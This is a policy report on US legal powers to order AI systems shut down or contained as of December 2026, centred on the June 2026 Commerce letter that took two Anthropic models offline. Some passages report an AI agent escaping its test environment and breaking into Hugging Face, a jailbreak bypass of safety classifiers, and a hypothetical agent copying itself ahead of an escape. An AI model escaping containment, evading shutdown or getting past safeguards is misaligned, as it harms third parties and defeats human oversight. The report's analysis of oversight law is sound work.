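# US federal authority to shut down AI systems: its legal status and its containment requirements as of December 2026

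## What it means for the government to order an AI system shut down

No US statute gives the federal government a general power to shut down AI systems. The executive branch has forced AI models offline once, in June 2026, using export law. Federal standards on stopping and containing AI systems are voluntary.

All of this was still true on December 6, 2026. The best-known proposal in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), was pending in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Senate had blocked a separate shutdown bill in September. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) found little movement toward writing federal standards into statute.

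The export case concerned Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two models made by Anthropic. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Commerce has since withdrawn the restriction, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This is the only publicly known case of its kind, but there may be others, because the department does not publish letters imposing such restrictions, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

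The federal standards document closest to the subject is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, an October 2026 list of ten practices from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Its opening sentence describes the practices as voluntary. The safety pledges that companies have made to the White House are also voluntary, although six companies have now accepted deadlines for hiring outside auditors and setting internal controls (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

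### How a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Training, the process that produces the weights, uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less computing than training, but a popular service has to answer millions of people at once.

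A developer runs copies of a model on many machines, usually spreading each copy over several chips because one chip has too little memory. It places the machines in several data centers so that a fault at one site does not end the service. A user's request arrives through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. Software behind the interface checks the account and passes the request to a machine with spare capacity. That machine performs the inference and returns the answer, and the user cannot tell which copy answered or which city it ran in.

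AI agents add a layer of software to the model. NIST, NSA and CISA define agents as systems that can act autonomously toward a goal, typically built from at least one generative model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools. The scaffolding commonly holds passwords or digital keys, carries out the commands that the model writes, and returns the results to the model for its next step. It may run on a customer's computer while the model runs in the developer's data center, in which case one company controls the scaffolding and another controls the model.

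Hosting further divides control of a model. A cloud company can run copies in its own data centers and sell access through its own accounts. Some large customers run a copy inside their own networks. Some developers publish the weights, after which anyone with the hardware can run the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and US government testers have since assessed the model, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

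### What "shut down" can mean

The instruction "shut it down" is ambiguous because an operator could comply in several ways that have quite different effects.

Stopping inference means that the machines no longer run the model, but the weights stay in storage and the operator can restart the service at any time. Ending user access is milder. The interface closes and customers get error messages, but the machines may keep running, and the developer's staff may keep using the model internally. An operator can also suspend a single account or throttle the service so that everyone gets fewer answers per minute.

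Halting a training run prevents a new model from being completed and doesn't interrupt anyone's service. Developers save the partly trained weights at intervals, so a halted run can usually resume from the last save. Disabling an agent's credentials locks it out of the systems they opened, but the model can still produce text, and the agent can still use any credentials it has obtained elsewhere. Cutting power to a data center stops everything in the building, including unrelated customers' work, but copies of the model in other buildings keep running.

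None of these actions destroys the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve them. The bill lists stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting down as separate abilities.

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 piece by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts shutdown actions by the level at which they take effect, from chips and data centers up to networks and software. Actions at every level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Each level also has an "intervention owner", the party able to carry out the action, which may not be the model's developer.

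A shutdown order addressed to the developer accomplishes little if a cloud company or a customer runs the copy causing the trouble. Feldgoise and colleagues compare a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped its test environment without the operator's knowledge. Blocking an address or an account may stop the criminal, but stopping the escaped agent may require several broader measures at once, which different owners would have to coordinate. Before issuing any order, an official would need to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify afterwards that it worked. Oil refineries and chemical plants have had standardized emergency shutdown systems for years, but a refinery has one site and one operator, while copies of an AI system may be run by different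 companies.

### Order, capability and containment

Public debate uses "kill switch" for at least three things that the law would have to treat separately.

A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system. The example used here is the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to the two models.

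A shutdown capability is an operator's technical means of stopping a system or cutting off access to it. For example, a control that lets the engineer on duty stop one model at every site within a minute would be a shutdown capability, even if no official ever asks for it to be used.

Containment means keeping a model within the computers, networks and permissions it has been given, for example by testing a new model on machines without internet access.

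Any one of these can exist without the others. In its June 2026 letter, for example, the government ordered a restriction that Anthropic lacked the capability to apply selectively in the time it had. Anthropic said it had no feasible way to block only foreign persons on short notice, so it disabled the models for all users worldwide, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

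In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A shutdown order could have come only after this containment failure, and even a working off switch would have prevented the break-in only if someone had noticed in time to use it. Within days, two members of Congress responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers the capability to shut systems down and orders to do so. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking containment language for a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

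Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the attention to shutdown is misplaced. In remarks that Giella reported, he argued that lawmakers should require monitoring instead, because AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being turned off. The June episode partly supports him, since Anthropic did manage to turn its models off, though it had no way to do so selectively. But his argument applies to systems whose operator knows what they are doing and can still turn them off. It is weaker for an agent already active on somebody else's machines.

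Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Giella's definition of a kill switch covers both an emergency shutdown and a control that revokes a system's internet access, though the latter is closer to containment. In cybersecurity, "containment" has long meant limiting the damage once an intrusion is under way. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services used it that way in an abstract for a workshop whose program NIST (2026) published in May. He listed containment, eradication and recovery together as one phase of incident response, and argued that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline, an inference endpoint or an agent. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA put shutting down undesired activity in the response stage and verifying containment in the recovery stage, to be finished before an agent resumes work.

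### The agencies

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to issue shutdown orders to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the cabinet department responsible for domestic security. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from attack. The Commerce Department administers export controls on commercial technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security, and it acted against Anthropic's models under that authority. Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a laboratory for measurement science and standards.

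The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Trump administration created it in June 2025 by reforming the AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2025). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the administration's current term for AI. NIST describes the center's work as testing, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, and does not mention any power to issue orders. The center has also moved closer to the president. In November, the Associated Press found that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

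### The forms that federal policy takes

Whether a company must obey a shutdown order depends on the kind of document the government uses to issue it. The table lists these documents roughly from the most durable to the least binding.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone the text covers | A later statute, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |
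| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute grants | Everyone within the rule's scope | A new rule, a court, or Congress |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private companies only where a statute lets the president reach them | A new order from any president, a court, or a statute |
| Order to one company | An agency, under a statute or regulation | The company that receives it | The agency that issued it, or a court |
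| Voluntary agreement | The government and the companies that sign | No one, in law | Any party that walks away |
| Technical standard | NIST or another standards body | No one, unless a statute, regulation or contract requires compliance | The body that wrote it |

More durable measures take longer to put in place. A statute must pass both chambers of Congress, and a regulation normally requires a published proposal and a comment period. A letter to one company requires neither process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no review by other agencies and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce later undid the letter just as easily.

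Even a regulation can quickly lose its force when an administration's policy changes. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to model weights. According to Just Security, the Trump administration had announced by May that it would rescind the rule, and according to Mayer Brown, the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

For AI safety, the current White House has mostly chosen the voluntary measures in the lower rows of the table. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary channel for developers to cooperate with the government before releasing frontier models. When the administration presented another order and an accord with industry on September 29, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive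 order and industry accord*). A company that breaks such an accord does not break the law, but it may suffer embarrassment or lose favor in Washington, which can deter a firm that sells to the government.

The forms can also work together. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct DHS to write regulations, authorize it to send orders to single companies, and have it publish voluntary standards on how to carry out a shutdown. Without such a statute, an agency that wants to issue an order has to find its authority in an older law written for another purpose. By the end of June, a customer of Anthropic had sued over Commerce's letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

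## Powers the federal government already had before 2026

Besides export control law, which Commerce used in June 2026, an official trying to stop an AI system could look to a law on wartime production, a law on foreign economic threats, a 1934 communications law, a power to direct federal agencies' computer security, and the courts' ordinary power to forbid illegal conduct. None of them clearly lets an official, acting alone, order a private American developer to stop running a model inside the United States.

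*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal survey from the Institute for Law & AI, considered most of these laws. The survey was about a licensing system for advanced AI, a bigger undertaking than a single shutdown order, and concluded that existing law could supply only parts of such a system.

| Power | What must happen first | Who acts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
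| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president judges that the order promotes the national defense | The president, or a department to which he has delegated the power | Companies that can supply the materials, services or facilities |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat, largely from abroad | The president, usually through Treasury or Commerce | Anyone under US jurisdiction, for dealings that involve a foreign interest |
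| Communications Act, section 706 | The president proclaims a war or emergency | The president | Radio stations, certain devices and wire communication facilities |
| CISA emergency directive | A substantial threat to an agency's information security | DHS, through CISA | Federal civilian agencies |
| Court injunction | The government shows a likely violation of a law it can enforce | A federal judge | The defendant, and those who knowingly act with it |

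### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Its compulsory powers are in Title I. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of other work. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires.

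The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the Act's priority power as queue-jumping. It lets the government get the same product from an AI company as other customers, only sooner, so it can't be used to stop a model.

The government might be able to shut down an AI system through its power to allocate resources under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The Institute for Law & AI described two ways to use this power as a partial licensing system. Commerce could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or it could order developers that didn't to put other work ahead of their frontier models. By the same reasoning, the government could claim a cloud company's capacity for defense work and leave a developer without computing power. The institute thought its two examples were unlikely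 and said that nobody had used Title I so aggressively.

The main obstacle is that the Act is about supply, so an order whose only purpose was to stop a service would have to be framed as a decision about who should receive it. Critics of the Biden administration's use of the Act similarly argued that it covers production, not restriction. The institute found that argument legally dubious, but the Biden order only collected information, and the objection would be much stronger against a shutdown.

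The president also may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would cause real hardship. President Trump made that finding for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020. A dangerous model is not a scarce material, although the chips it runs on may be. It is unsettled whether the limit applies to computing time rented from a cloud company.

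There is little precedent for using the allocation power. The institute wrote that no one had used it since the Cold War. Rozenshtein counts its use during the pandemic, and he seems to be right, because in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued an allocation order that kept masks and gloves from leaving the country. That order stopped private sales, but its purpose was to save the goods for American hospitals.

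In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude model without contract terms that barred its use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the legality would depend on whether Claude without those terms was an existing product or a new one, because the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. A developer could raise the same objection if the government ordered it to build a shutdown capability it lacked. Refusing would carry some risk because willfully defying a Title I order is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

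Title I may also be about to lapse. The Act has always had an expiration date, and Congress had most recently moved it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill then changed the date to December 11, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 and became law in early September.

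As of December 3, Congress had not agreed on what would follow, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, considered another short extension of government funding the most likely outcome. The last stopgap also extended the Act, and the next one may do the same. If Congress passes nothing, the government will lose its Title I powers over AI along with the rest.

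### The 2023 executive order

The Biden administration used a different part of the Act, section 705, which lets the president gather information by regulation or subpoena. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used it to require reporting on "dual-use foundation models", roughly the frontier models of the day. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any model then on the market had used.

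Developers had to tell Commerce about their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming. The reports specifically had to cover tests for self-replication, and the order's definition of a covered model included models that could evade human control through deception. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report. Commerce was demanding reports by the end of January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

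The order did not authorize anyone to halt a training run, block a release or take a model offline. It did not require developers to have a shutdown capability or meet a containment standard. A company that found its model could copy itself to other machines had to report the result, and doing so satisfied the reporting duty regardless of what the company then did with the model.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. That ended the requirement that every large developer report test results and security details to the government. The revocation removed no shutdown power because the order had not created one. It also left Section 705 in place, so a president could impose a similar requirement again for as long as Congress keeps that section in force.

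### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the legal basis for most US economic sanctions, is worded much more like a shutdown power. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. He may then "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" a wide range of dealings in property, including its use and transfer.

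The property must be something in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. The law therefore suits a case in which a Chinese company rents American servers to run a model, but is poorly suited to an American company with American customers. Still, a frontier developer usually has some foreign customers, and the government could forbid dealings with them. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the president could require American labs to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Even then, the law would apply only to the foreign sales, and the same model would remain available to users in the United States.

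The Biden order used IEEPA in this limited way. It told Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, relying on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have required the companies to report when a foreign customer's purchase could lead to the training of a model useful for cyberattacks.

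Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. A similar exemption covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Commerce restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, after finding that the restrictions probably violated these limits. Those cases are the closest the courts have come to testing whether the government can use IEEPA to shut down a popular online service.

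A chatbot's answers look much like informational material. Model weights are harder to classify, and the institute considered it unsettled whether the exemption covers sending them overseas. In its discussion of free speech, the institute noted that weights direct a computer's operations and that no human can read them. A government lawyer would probably make the same point about the exemption.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The majority rejected the government's argument that the words "regulate" and "importation" granted this power, reasoning that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The ruling narrowed the statute but left its listed powers intact. An order that prohibited a foreign company from using an American model would rest on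 the word "prohibit", which is in the statute.

The ruling is a bigger obstacle to a broad reading of IEEPA. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it means to give the executive a vast new power. He wrote that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes too. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, and the three liberal justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. Still, the Court has already rejected one broad reading of IEEPA, and an administration would need another to justify a purely domestic shutdown.

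### Section 706 of the Communications Act

People sometimes call section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the U.S. Code) the president's "internet kill switch". It contains two separate powers.

Once the president proclaims a national emergency, subsection (c) lets him close radio stations, as well as any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and "is suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress was thinking of transmitters that could guide enemy bombers. Nearly all computers emit some radiation in that range, and the Institute for Law & AI thought the definition could arguably cover most of the servers used for AI. But the institute doubted that courts would accept that servers are navigational aids, and thought the government was unlikely to try this argument.

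Subsection (d) covers "any facility or station for wire communication", which more naturally describes the network equipment in a data center. The president can use this power only after proclaiming a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States; a general emergency is not enough. An AI system run by a domestic company would not ordinarily meet that condition, however badly it behaved.

Both powers are for closing or taking over communication facilities, and neither addresses stopping one customer's software while the rest of the building keeps working. A Lawfare article on whether the administration could make companies submit models for review dismissed the use of IEEPA or the Communications Act as a stretched reading that courts would probably not accept. A shutdown order differs from a review system, but it would need a similarly stretched reading.

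### CISA emergency directives

CISA can order computer systems off a network within hours, but only if they are run by or for a federal agency. Under the federal information security statute, the secretary of homeland security may respond to a substantial threat to an agency's information security by issuing an emergency directive to the head of that agency. The directive can require "any lawful action" in operating a system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency.

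In December 2020, after Russian hackers hid malicious code in the network management product SolarWinds Orion, CISA told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and to report back by noon the next day. CISA could similarly order every civilian agency to revoke an AI agent's credentials and cut its connections.

The directive would bind only the agencies. CISA's authority to issue such directives doesn't cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, national security systems or private companies, including those that run power grids and hospitals. Many private firms follow CISA's directives anyway because the technical advice is good. But the owners of the machines affected in the SolarWinds case wanted the intruders out, and a developer who wants to keep a model running has no similar reason to cooperate.

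### Injunctions and orders to delete models

A federal judge can order a private company to stop an activity immediately, and can punish it for contempt if it continues. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, cannot issue such an order themselves. They have to go to court and show that the company is breaking, or is about to break, a law they enforce.

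For the FTC, that law is usually section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the harm. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before any harm occurs. The Institute for Law & AI argued that releasing a model without reasonable safety practices might be unfair, by analogy with the FTC's cases against companies with poor data security. When the institute wrote, no court had accepted that theory for a frontier model. The institute also reported that some commentators consider consumer law poorly suited to dangers such as weapons development.

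The FTC has obtained the deletion of AI models, which is more drastic than a shutdown because it destroys the weights. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, settled charges that it had misled users about face recognition, and agreed to delete the models it had built with their photos. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, settled in 2023 by accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance in its stores and agreeing to delete photos and algorithms derived from them. Both were negotiated settlements over misused data or harm to customers, with companies that could survive without the models. They were also slow, since FTC investigations commonly take months or years, and they provide little evidence of what a judge would do to a frontier developer that refused to settle.

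The Justice Department has a narrower statute but a better precedent for shutting down software remotely. A law on fraud injunctions lets the attorney general sue to stop an ongoing wire fraud, and lets the court take whatever action is warranted to prevent continuing and substantial injury. In 2011 the department used that law and a wiretapping statute against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal banking passwords. A judge let the government replace the criminals' servers with its own and send thousands of strangers' infected computers a command to stop running the software.

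Coreflood's operators, however, were committing fraud and had built the stop command into their software. If a model damages systems through a malfunction, there may be no fraud or wiretapping, and the department cannot bring a case without a violation of that kind.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The federal government has much clearer rules about stopping AI when it is the customer. For civilian agencies, those rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. The Trump administration issued it in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era version.

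The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards, and keep suitable human oversight. Where practicable, they must also ensure the system has a fail-safe to limit the risk of significant harm. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency must safely discontinue any use that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer has granted a waiver.

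The memorandum imposes a duty to stop, but its technical requirement is modest. It does not define a fail-safe in engineering terms or specify how quickly one must work. An agency could comply by returning a task to human staff. The memorandum also exempts AI used in national security systems.

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 under which its systems should be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. A January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, applied that principle to weapons design. Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for turning system functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or request further instructions from an operator.

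These rules govern how officials and officers choose and use AI. A developer that sells to the government may have to meet them under its contract, and the Institute for Law & AI thought courts would probably uphold AI safety conditions in federal contracts generally. But a company can avoid the conditions by not selling to the government, and the rules give no agency power over the copies of a system that other customers use.

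In February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported. He was acting as the head of an organization changing suppliers, and his instruction did not require Anthropic to switch anything off for its private customers.

### An unwilling developer on a commercial cloud

Suppose an American developer runs an AI agent on servers rented from an American cloud company, and the agent has begun breaking into other companies' systems. Officials ask the developer to stop the agent, but it refuses, saying the evidence is wrong and a shutdown would ruin its business.

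A court injunction comes closest to what the officials need. It can order the developer to stop inference and revoke the agent's credentials, and it can take effect within hours if the judge grants a temporary restraining order. It also binds anyone who has notice of it and acts in concert with the developer, so the government could argue that it covers the cloud company. The developer's refusal would help the government's case, because the developer could no longer claim that it did not know what the agent was doing. Prosecutors might also get a warrant to seize the servers as instruments of a crime.

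Seeking a court order fails if the government acts before there is a violation to prove. Suppose an AI agent has only been copying itself to new machines within its developer's own account, and outside experts believe it is about to escape. That may be the best moment to intervene, but no one has yet suffered a fraud or an intrusion. The FTC could argue that consumer injury is likely, but no court has tested that theory against a frontier developer. The developer would answer that an order shutting down its model restrains speech, and that claim is also unsettled. A court order does little about copies that other people run, especially abroad.

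IEEPA would be the better choice if the developer were foreign, because the president could block its dealings with the cloud company without asking a judge first. If the developer were American, he would have to find both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Allocation under the Defense Production Act requires neither finding and could in theory take the servers away. But the president would have to justify taking computing capacity as a defense need, and the developer could move to another cloud unless he took capacity there too. CISA could protect the agencies that used the agent, but no one else.

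Officials would probably call the cloud company before trying to use any of these powers. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer whose software is attacking others, so the provider could cut off the agent without a government order. This would depend on the company's goodwill and its reading of its own contract, and there would be no outside provider to call if the developer owned the data center.

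## June 2026: the Commerce Department order that took two Anthropic models offline

The Commerce Department can apply export control law to a single company by letter, without a declared emergency or a judge's approval. On June 12, 2026, it sent such a letter to Anthropic. Two of the company's models went offline worldwide that evening and stayed offline for 18 days.

### From the launch to the letter

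On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so the company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

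According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming those safeguards before the launch. The company said none of them had found a "universal jailbreak", a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

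Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower bypass. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

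Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Lutnick told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes this passage from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

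The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said only that the order took effect immediately. By late evening the company had disabled both models for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that Lutnick had cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be accurate if Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulations require Commerce to find but left out the evidence for it. This would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details.

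### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. When BIS wants every exporter to get a license for something new, it normally publishes a rule.

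An is-informed letter is quicker because it binds a company as soon as BIS tells it that a particular export now needs a license, with no public notice or comment period. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's is-informed letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The second is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence agencies in certain countries.

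The letter applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a visiting French colleague has exported it to France. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Commerce treated access to the two models the same way, so a Canadian customer in Toronto and a Canadian employee at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters both needed a license.

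Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. A French student in Boston could not lawfully use Fable 5, though an American in Paris still could. People using the models through other companies' software were even harder to identify, because Anthropic might know only which company held the account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned business customers that the restriction could cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passed prompts to the models.

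Anthropic cut off Americans as well, because it could not check nationality in real time and mistakes carried criminal penalties. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring the company's foreign staff might also keep out some researchers it needed to fix the problem.

### The negotiations and the partial release

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on Sunday, June 14, asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday, Anthropic's senior technical staff met with Commerce officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

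Four members of Congress from both parties, including Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what specific criteria the department would use to restore access. They wanted answers by June 26.

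On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter instead of issuing a general rule. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organizations, and according to Mayer Brown they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

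The June 26 letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense for an export restriction, because the government could vet a short list of Mythos 5 users but had to rely on Fable 5's safeguards to control what the public did with it.

### What Commerce required before it lifted the order

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Fox Business, Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane set out and which Sobhan also reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026):

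- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models and future ones
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Anthropic said in its own announcement that it had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing center, had examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

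Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It offered to report significant jailbreaks promptly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work the company was already doing.

It is unclear how much of this Commerce demanded. The three commitments come from Lutnick's letter, while the classifier and its 99% figure come from Anthropic. Spencer Fane noted that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticized the settlement for leaving no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government.

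Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for deciding that either had happened, and he did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. He gave no assurances to Anthropic's customers, whose businesses the order had interrupted.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

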